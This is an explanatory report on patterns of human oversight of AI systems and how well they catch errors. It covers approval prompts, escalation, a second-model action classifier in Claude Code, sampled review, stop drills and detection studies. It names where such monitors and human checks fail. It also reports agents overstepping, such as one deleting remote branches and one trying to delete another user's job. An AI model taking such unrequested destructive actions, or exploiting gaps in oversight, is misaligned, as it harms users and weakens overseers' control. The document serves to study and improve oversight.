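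Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000 requests in a day and escalates 100. It settles the other 900 with an average confidence of 97%. If its confidence scores are accurate, about 27 of those 900 decisions are wrong, and the clerk sees none of them. If the scores are too high, more decisions are wrong. Escalation also fails when the threshold is too cautious, because the clerk receives so many easy cases that the hard ones no longer stand out.

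An agent can also pause in the middle of a task to ask a question. The agent itself detects that it needs something only the user can supply, so no threshold has to send the case to a reviewer. In Anthropic's example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't have the cap amount, so it asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Answering a specific question takes the user much less effort than reviewing a list of commands.

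Anthropic places its models in ambiguous situations during training and rewards them for pausing instead of making assumptions. It reports that the model checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Most of the additional contact on harder tasks therefore comes from the model. This is convenient for the user, but it makes oversight depend on the judgement of the model being overseen.

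Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where asking the user a question would have helped. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared copy of the code. In another example, adapted from the log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The agent did not ask because it had treated its guess as fact. An agent can also ask too often, and then its questions become more prompts for the user to click through.

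A cruder trigger, such as a count of blocked actions, can serve as a backstop because it doesn't depend on the agent detecting a problem. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent normally tries a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software halts the agent and hands the matter to the user. If the agent is running with no way to ask a user, the software ends the process.

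### Two people for one decision

Article 14 requires two-person verification for the stadium's face matches, but any organisation can adopt it for rare, serious decisions. A software company might require two engineers to approve any command that deletes customer data. Like the stadium's stewards, the engineers should both see the original evidence and answer separately. The company also needs a rule for disagreements, and the safest is not to delete the data.

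The benefit depends on how independent the two engineers are. If each misses 20% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If both rely on the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same commands, and the figure could stay close to 20%. Using two engineers can also increase false overrides. If each wrongly rejects 5% of harmless commands and either can block one, the company will block almost 10% of them.

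This pattern usually decays because each person relies on the other. The first engineer approves quickly because a colleague will check, and the colleague approves quickly, assuming the first already has. Showing both of them the full evidence won't prevent this if they know nobody ever looks at their individual answers.

### Time to object, and a button to stop

A veto window opens when the system has made a decision and closes when the decision takes effect. During that time the overseer sees a list of pending decisions and can cancel or change any of them. The pattern suits decisions that can wait a day or two and that an informed person can judge at a glance, such as sending a batch of letters or making a scheduled price change. It takes less work than a gate because the overseer can concentrate on entries that look odd.

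A two-day window that opens at 6 p.m. on Friday closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone has returned to the office. Counting only working hours solves this. A more serious problem is that an untouched decision has the same outcome whether the overseer agreed with it or never saw it. The software can at least record whether anyone opened the case. The deployer could also hold back any decision that nobody has opened, but the window would then work as a gate for those decisions, because they could not take effect until someone opened them.

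In live monitoring, a person watches the system at work instead of reviewing a list of decisions. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, an operator watches camera feeds and overall figures for a fleet of warehouse robots that navigate and pick items by themselves. The operator uses their own understanding of the warehouse to decide when to intervene, and might halt one robot or the whole fleet after an alarm or a strange movement. This works when problems develop slowly enough for a person to react and when halting is safe. A warehouse robot can stop where it is, but halting a coding agent halfway through moving a database may leave records in both places.

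Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 article on the "ironies of automation" that automation changes the human role instead of removing it, and often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it. For example, an operator who has not steered a robot for a year may have to take over in a situation that the robot could not handle.

Long exposure to a system can also make its overseer less independent. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts on its own, and the clinician can change its priorities or act on a case it has missed. Over time the clinician comes to see danger the way the system does, even when overriding it, and would then be likely to overlook the same patients. To give the clinician an outside comparison, a hospital could have someone who does not work with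 the system every day review a few cases.

### Checking a sample afterwards

Sampled review follows a schedule or a quota. For example, a supervisor might open 50 of the chatbot's finished conversations every Friday and compare each decision with the shop's refund policy. The supervisor can correct individual mistakes where that is still possible and have the system changed so that it stops making them. Because no decision waits for the review, this pattern can handle more decisions than people could approve one by one in advance.

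Checking a random sample of decisions is a good way to measure common faults but a poor way to find rare ones quickly. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, five of them contain a certain serious error, and a reviewer checks a random 10%. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). After three months and 15 such errors, it is about 79%. The reviewer also has to recognise the error on seeing it.

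Targeted review covers part of that gap. The supervisor can check every complaint and every unusually large refund in addition to the random sample. Complaints alone would miss most overpayments, because customers rarely report receiving too much money.

Sampled review also fails when the supervisor records the chatbot's mistakes in a spreadsheet that nobody with the power to change the chatbot reads. According to Baum and Laux, asynchronous involvement works by changing the system's later behaviour, so recording mistakes is not enough if nobody uses the record to make changes.

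### Limits set in advance

When a system acts too fast or too often for a person to follow, people can still set limits beforehand on what it may do. A cap on refunds is the simplest kind. If an action would exceed a limit, the software blocks it or sends it to a person. The software applies the limit equally to every refund, whereas a person checking each one could get tired.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with several kinds of limits. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits through version control (software that keeps every earlier version). The second AI model checks everything else, including commands and web requests, against more than twenty rules. These cover actions such as irreversible deletion, switching off logs, and sending internal data outside.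 By default, the model treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, but the user can add other trusted places or change the rules.

Limits fail when the people who set them did not foresee a situation or wrote a rule too broadly. Many users had given Claude Code blanket permission to run commands because it was convenient. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions because they would let the commands that could do the most damage run without review by the second model. Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions will inevitably be incomplete.

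Some limits also need interpretation, which can be wrong. Anthropic tested the second model on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and the model let 17% of them through. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user asked an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

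A user who turns on auto mode without reading the rules has accepted Anthropic's limits and set none of their own, so it would be a stretch to call them an overseer. Baum and Laux's definition also requires an overseer to be able to monitor the system consciously and intervene. A manager who sets a refund cap in January and never looks at the refunds again therefore doesn't qualify either, though the cap may still prevent a lot of harm.

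### Loosening oversight in stages

A deployer can begin with a strict pattern and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah began such a pilot in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways. It offers topical treatments but no oral medication, and it doesn't cover severe acne. These limits stay the same as the human checks change.

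For the pilot's first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, which extends to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician checks a weekly sample.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a somewhat different version from the company's blog. Two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews are at least weekly in the second, and the third covers a monthly sample of 10% of prescriptions, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions a single physician in the first stage and daily reviews in the second. With weekly reviews, a patient could use an unsuitable cream for seven days before a physician looked at the case.

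The company has said publicly that the system can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third stage of a pilot that began on 5 October could not start before 28 December.

These conditions are much better than a promise to relax the checks once everyone feels comfortable, but they prove less than they might seem to. If no serious adverse event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. Agreement with physicians is also weaker evidence if they see the AI's proposal before forming their own opinion, because automation bias would raise the agreement rate. These thresholds may be acceptable for mild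 acne and topical treatments, but they would be hard to defend for a drug that can cause a fatal reaction in one patient in 200.

The pilot's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and binds Nolla to its safety protocol. Any change to the protocol needs a written amendment signed by all parties, so Nolla cannot shrink the sample on its own when its physicians are busy. The company is fully responsible for monitoring, and its terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

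Utah's earlier experience suggests that the first stage can last a long time. Doctronic, another company, has an AI that helps renew prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending that programme, arguing that renewals require a fresh clinical assessment. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in early November a practitioner was still authorising every request.

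Only the first stage of the acne pilot could count as meaningful review under Utah's draft law. The later stages would not qualify because the draft excludes checks on a sample and checks after the output has reached the patient. It also excludes review by an overloaded, rushed or poorly informed clinician, so whether the first stage qualifies would depend on the physicians' workload and on what the system shows them. Nonalgorithmic reports that systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla has, so the draft would still allow the looser patterns in supervised trials.

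### Matching a pattern to the decision

The choice of oversight pattern depends first on speed. If an output takes effect before a person can respond, the only options are limits set in advance and review afterwards. The next factors are volume, which limits the share of cases a person can realistically see, and how easily a missed mistake can be reversed. Most systems will need a combination of patterns. The refund chatbot could cap refunds, escalate requests above €200 to a clerk and leave the rest to a weekly sample, because the shop can correct a wrong €15 refund later.

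| Pattern | Speed | Volume | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Each action can wait for a person | Low | Suits actions that are hard to undo |
| Approval of a whole plan | The start can wait, and the steps can then run quickly | Many steps, few plans | Most steps should be reversible; the others need separate approval |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | Difficult cases can wait, and the rest proceed at once | High, if few cases need a person | Mistakes in the cases that proceed should be minor or reversible |
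| The system pausing to ask | The task can wait for an answer | Many steps, few questions | Suits choices that are hard to undo, if the system recognises them |
| Two-person verification | There is time for two separate checks | Very low | Suits serious and irreversible decisions |
| Veto window | The decision can wait for hours or days | Low to moderate | Useful where reversal is difficult later, but an occasional miss must be tolerable |
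| Live monitoring with a stop | Trouble develops more slowly than a person reacts | High, if the display makes trouble visible | Halting must be safe, and earlier damage should be small or repairable |
| Sampled review afterwards | Outputs can take effect at once | Very high | Individual mistakes should be minor or reversible |
| Limits set in advance | Any speed, including faster than a person can react | Any volume | Suits irreversible harm that someone can foresee |

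## What makes oversight effective

Human oversight improves results only if the overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones and act on the difference. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to plan treatments. One applies the plans automatically. The other, which most people would probably trust more, has doctors review and change them. Suppose DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors, working alone, 80%. A doctor who approves everything leaves accuracy at 90%, and one who always prefers their own diagnosis lowers it to 80%. To do better than DocBot, the doctor has to recognise which of its diagnoses are wrong.

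In-Mind finds strong evidence that adding a human overseer makes people more willing to accept AI, but much less evidence that it reduces the risks. An ineffective overseer can therefore do harm by making a system look safer than it is.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective, and that these four conditions are sufficient.

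Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. A university officer who oversees an AI that ranks applicants might see that it has misread a diploma and enter the right score. If the university still sends out offers based on the original ranking, the officer lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call an option that has no effect a pseudo-option, and a broken stop button is another example.

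Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy. Suppose the university acts on the officer's corrections, and the officer is alert and wants a fair result. The officer still cannot discover the misread diploma if the screen shows only a final score.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. A remote operator might see that a driverless car is heading for a flooded road, know which command would stop it and want to send it, but fall asleep after two nights without rest. The job itself can also weaken self-control. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of vehicles whose work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. That overseer soon loses epistemic access too, because they aren't looking at the warnings.

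Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. An overseer without them can make the results worse despite having the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires. The paper's example is a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately marks down people of colour whom the system has ranked highly.

The list of four conditions mainly helps match remedies to faults. Better on-screen explanations can improve epistemic access, but they don't help an officer whose employer ignores corrections. Sterz and colleagues consider sixteen factors and expect only training to help with all four conditions. Accountability may make overseers more attentive, but it can also discourage overrides that they would have to justify.

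The definition relies on vague words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues keep it vague on purpose, because overseeing a surgical robot requires more than overseeing a spam filter, but they do not say how much is enough in a given case. An organisation could honestly believe that its overseers meet all four conditions even if those overseers miss half the errors, so it also has to measure results.

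### What organisations wrongly take for granted

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out twelve assumptions that organisations and regulators should not rely on:

- **About the technology:** the system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand over to a person when a case is unusual.
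- **About people working with it:** automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; operators have the authority to decide; people and machines do better together; operators have adequate means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for the system's faults.
- **About the people themselves:** operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions.

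Some of these are true in some workplaces. The mistake is to build a safeguard on them without checking.

Operators need the authority to overrule a system, and it is easy to assume they have it when the software includes an override button. But they may fear the consequences of overruling a recommendation that later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could officially change a category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Inspecting only the software would not have revealed these obstacles.

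Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, went wrong because of the intentions that management encouraged in staff. The system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices, which staff were supposed to validate. The EDPS accepts that, in theory, staff had the power and understanding to override the system. But their performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. Hiring conscientious people is therefore not enough to ensure fitting intentions, because an employer's targets can undermine them.

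It is also dangerous to rely on a reviewer to compensate for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases, according to the EDPS, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes. Many of those doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to do so. A company that expects a reviewer to catch every mistake also has less reason to test the system properly before launch.

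### From one head scan to the whole hospital

A Polish adviser could at most correct one jobseeker's category. Only others could change the algorithm, the workload or the managers' instructions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by describing oversight as the work of an organisation. Its framework has a task layer, where people and the AI do the job, and an oversight layer, where people monitor and intervene in that work.

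One of their examples is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding. It highlights suspicious areas, estimates the probability of a haemorrhage and can move scans that look urgent up the radiologist's worklist. The task layer consists of the diagnosis, the tool, the doctors who use it and the hospital's protocols and IT systems. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for changes in the tool's performance, software that flags possible misdiagnoses, and the working time the hospital sets aside for oversight.

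One person can have several of these roles. A radiologist who uses the tool to read a scan works in the task layer, but takes on an oversight role when deciding that the tool is wrong and reporting the fault.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. For example, the radiologist sees that the tool has mistaken a harmless calcification for a bleed, and corrects the report.
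- Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases. Senior clinicians and safety staff review alert rates, overrides and incident reports every week or month. They can have the tool retrained, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers and regulators rely on audits and reports of adverse events, and can order retraining or withdraw the tool's certification.

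At each level, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they have to share their findings with the other levels. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool begins to miss small bleeds on its images. A radiologist who corrects one report may not pursue the error further. If the safety team sees twelve such corrections in a month, all from the new scanner, it can suspend the tool for that scanner's images. But if the radiologists correct their reports without logging the tool's mistakes, the team won't see the pattern. The tool also controls the order of the worklist, so a scan with a missed bleed may stay far down the queue and reach the radiologist too late.

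The framework also distinguishes three kinds of success, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. For example, if images do not get to the AI's server, the radiologist reads them unaided. The second, error detection, requires the radiologist to notice when a tool that seems to be working has given a wrong answer. The third, synergy, requires the radiologist to correct the wrong answers and leave the right ones alone, ideally so that the two together outperform either alone.

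Before an organisation designs the overseer's job, it should decide whether it needs someone to take over during a breakdown or to catch wrong answers. Someone who only has to take over can do other work until an alarm sounds, but someone who has to spot a wrong answer on an ordinary-looking scan needs to look closely at every scan.

### Catching errors without rejecting good outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying error detection with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is an AI error. Overriding an error is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Overriding a correct output is a false alarm, or false override, and accepting one is a correct acceptance.

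Suppose two clerks, Anna and Ben, each check the same 1,000 decisions by a refund chatbot, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden (hits) | 35 | 7 |
| Wrong decisions accepted (misses) | 15 | 43 |
| Correct decisions overridden (false alarms) | 95 | 123 |
| Correct decisions accepted (correct acceptances) | 855 | 827 |

Anna catches 35 of the 50 errors, a detection rate of 70%, and overrides 95 of the 950 correct decisions, a false-override rate of 10%. Ben catches 14% of the errors and overrides 13% of the correct decisions, so he would do about as well by picking cases at random.

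Sensitivity (d′) measures how well an overseer separates errors from correct outputs. The usual formula is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this formula to checking AI-assisted work. Anna's d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, while Ben's is close to zero.

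Willingness to intervene is separate from sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct decisions. If Anna's manager tells her to be more suspicious, she may catch 45 of the 50 errors instead of 35. But if her sensitivity stays the same, her false-override rate will rise from 10% to 30%, and she will overturn 285 correct decisions. To improve her sensitivity, the shop would have to give her something like better information, more training or more time.

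Even Anna's original performance leaves the shop worse off if it counts all mistakes equally. The chatbot alone made 50 wrong decisions. After her review there are 110, made up of the 15 errors she missed and the 95 correct decisions she overturned. She does fairly well by the standard of error detection but falls far short of synergy.

How suspicious should she be? In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how common errors are and what is at stake:

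β* = (share of correct outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (stakes for a correct output ÷ stakes for a wrong output)

The stakes for a correct output are the value of accepting it plus the harm of overriding it. For a wrong output, they are the value of catching it plus the harm of missing it. If these are equal, β* is 950 ÷ 50, or 19, so Anna should override only when what she sees is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. Under the theory's standard assumptions, she would catch only about 12 errors and make about five false overrides, leaving some 44 wrong decisions instead of the chatbot's 50. Her actual threshold is about 2, which would suit a task where a wrong output mattered nearly ten times as much as a correct one. She may be overriding too readily for refunds, though the same threshold might be too high for head scans.

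The same analysis works for unfair outputs once the organisation has chosen a standard of fairness.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Overseers of a good system see few errors, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the problem also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

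Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to intervene. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, so hits and false alarms both fall. They also answer faster when they see no target, and look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they may miss a target because they never looked at it.

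Some of this reluctance is reasonable for the refund clerk. If the chatbot improves from 50 errors per 1,000 decisions to five, the best threshold rises from 19 to 199 when a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm. The reluctance is dangerous for the radiologist, because one missed bleed can matter more than many unnecessary second looks. It also tends to grow without anyone deciding that it should.

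Adding reviewers does not reduce every kind of mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) compared individual and pooled judgements and found that pooling reduced most kinds of mistake. But in one experiment where only 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding judgements did not lower the miss rate.

### Interfaces and workload

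Rare errors make oversight difficult, and overseers may also be unsure what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience student answers that an AI had already marked. The participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they later described as inefficient. Some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

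The participants then discussed what they needed and designed interfaces on paper. They wanted to understand their role and how the AI worked, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues and the AI. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so they could focus on the ones that mattered, such as those of students just below the pass mark. Other ideas included confidence scores, reminders to take breaks, and a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors.

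Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task, because deciding on every test would have drawn them back into grading. This design suits an overseer who looks for patterns or checks selected cases, but it would work poorly for a clerk who has to approve every refund. Some participants also gave up the ability to change marks directly, and one group proposed asking the AI to re-evaluate the test instead. That keeps oversight separate from grading but reduces the overseer's causal power, since the AI could make the same mistake again.

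The workshops also showed that overseers' feelings about the people affected can influence their willingness to intervene. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students. Another preferred to look for marks that were too low, reasoning that extra points do not hurt anyone. Overseers like these might catch harsh mistakes and let generous ones through, so an organisation should measure the two separately.

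Faas and colleagues turned the findings into twelve design considerations, including variety, feedback, autonomy and manageable workloads. These are useful prompts for designers, but the researchers did not test whether the paper interfaces helped anyone catch more errors. One group proposed a friendly chatbot with a human name, which might make the work more pleasant but the overseer less critical.

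### How an organisation can test its own oversight

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but by itself it is weak evidence of how well oversight works. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been approving whatever the system proposed, or the system may have been wrong 5% of the time and the officers caught every mistake. Two overseers, Anna and Ben, could each override 130 decisions out of 1,000 even if Anna caught five times as many errors. A rising override rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have got worse or the overseers may have become more suspicious.

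The organisation needs cases with known answers to tell these explanations apart. Airport security uses a well-established method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A shop could add a few wrong refund decisions to Anna's queue each week, provided the software intercepts them before any money moves. If the software can't do that, planted errors belong in a test environment, as AESIA advises.

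The shop should also plant correct decisions that look strange, so that it can measure false overrides. With few planted errors, a perfect score can be misleading. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so catching ten out of ten gives 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 95%.

Planting errors makes errors more common, which can make overseers look better than they normally are. If a chatbot makes five mistakes per 1,000 decisions and the shop plants another 45, Anna meets ten times as many errors as usual. The shop can spread the planted cases thinly over several months, or keep planting them permanently so that the higher rate becomes normal for her. Some evidence supports planting them permanently. Researchers tried several ways to help people miss fewer rare targets, and only mixing in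 bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. It also increased false alarms, so the shop would have to track both misses and false alarms.

A second measurement can use real cases. An independent reviewer takes a random sample of decisions, including ones the clerk accepted, and judges them without seeing what the chatbot proposed or the clerk decided. The shop can then count how many of the chatbot's proposals and how many of the final decisions were right. If the final decisions are no better than the proposals, the clerk is not improving accuracy, whatever the override rate. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list this comparison of performance with and without oversight among their suggested measures in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, along with the overseers' mental workload and the time they take to resolve a problem.

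Time per case helps to explain a poor result, but the average matters less than whether the time varies with difficulty. A clerk who spends eight seconds each on a €10 refund and a disputed €900 holiday has probably not read the holiday file. But speed alone does not prove carelessness, since an experienced clerk can judge a simple case at a glance. The shop should compare detection rates for fast and slow reviews before it sets a minimum time, because a clerk can let a timer run out without reading the file.

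An organisation should also test the whole process of stopping an AI system, not only the stop button. In a stop drill for a coding agent, the company runs the agent on a copy of its systems, triggers a realistic fault without warning the overseer, and times how long it takes to notice the fault, decide to stop, find the control and halt the agent. An agent that takes two actions a second will take 180 actions if this process lasts 90 seconds. The company then checks whether any subagents kept running and whether the system reached a safe state. It should repeat the drill at night or when the usual overseer is on holiday, since the person on duty may not know where the control is or may think they need a manager's permission to use it.

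## How often people catch AI errors

In recent studies, people rejected anywhere from about 5% to 92% of wrong AI outputs, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the task. The lowest rate comes from testers who had already answered at least 50 approval prompts from a coding agent when a dangerous one appeared. The highest comes from doctors who had found the right answer themselves before an AI gave them a wrong one, and who saw no support for the wrong answer in the AI's sources.

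### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

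Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The second AI model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The human check added little to the second model's. The model stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the model had let through. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the model alone, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The other 110 would have got past both. The software developer Simon Willison makes a similar point about the 11% that auto mode misses, though he accepts that auto mode works better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps.

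Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the second model's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result favours a feature that it wanted more customers to use. The paid testers were not working on their own code, so they lacked a incentive that a programmer has to read the prompt when a week's work is at risk. The detection rate in real use could therefore be higher. However, people usually take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the planted commands, both of which could make the real rate lower. Anthropic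 does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so readers cannot calculate how well the testers told dangerous commands from safe ones.

Data from ordinary use fit the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode. Many never see a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and most of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so the approval step caught no errors in those sessions.

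Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. A rejection does not prove that the plan contained an error, since the user may have preferred another approach. But the rejections show that people exercise judgement when a decision is worth thinking about.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using ones that its safety pipeline had flagged from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

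This comparison uses real code, unlike the experiment, but its design is weaker. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Every session in the comparison had already been flagged, so neither percentage applies to ordinary sessions. The gap makes it harder to dismiss the 13.6% as the result of bored testers, but it does not show that auto mode caused the difference.

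### Watching and interrupting

People can oversee an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that as Claude Code users gain experience, they rely less on manual approval and interrupt the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and experienced users in about 9%.

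Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee agents, with new users checking every step beforehand and seldom needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted.

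Anthropic lists other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because the user can run the code and see whether it works, whereas a lawyer overseeing an agent that drafts contracts has no such test.

An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user has caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who had already got enough help. The study therefore shows that many experienced users are paying attention, but not what share of the agent's errors they notice. Measuring that share would require planting errors, as Anthropic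 did with the approval prompts, in sessions where users watch the agent instead of approving its actions.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. When Anthropic's other customers use its models to take actions through their own software, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks show some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

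### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Medical studies can measure more precisely how often people catch AI errors, because researchers often know the right diagnosis. The best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up the radiologists' trust, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment and later work.

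| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The experiment used invented suggestions, 30% of them wrong, and no real patients, so it does not measure how many cancers radiologists miss in an ordinary clinic. The frequent errors also gave the radiologists more chance than usual to become suspicious.

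AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so this study too shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice. Still, the result raises a concern about any arrangement in which the overseer looks closely only at what the system has flagged.

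Some of this deference would also occur with human advisers. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so a hospital that replaced the AI with a confident senior colleague might still have the same problem.

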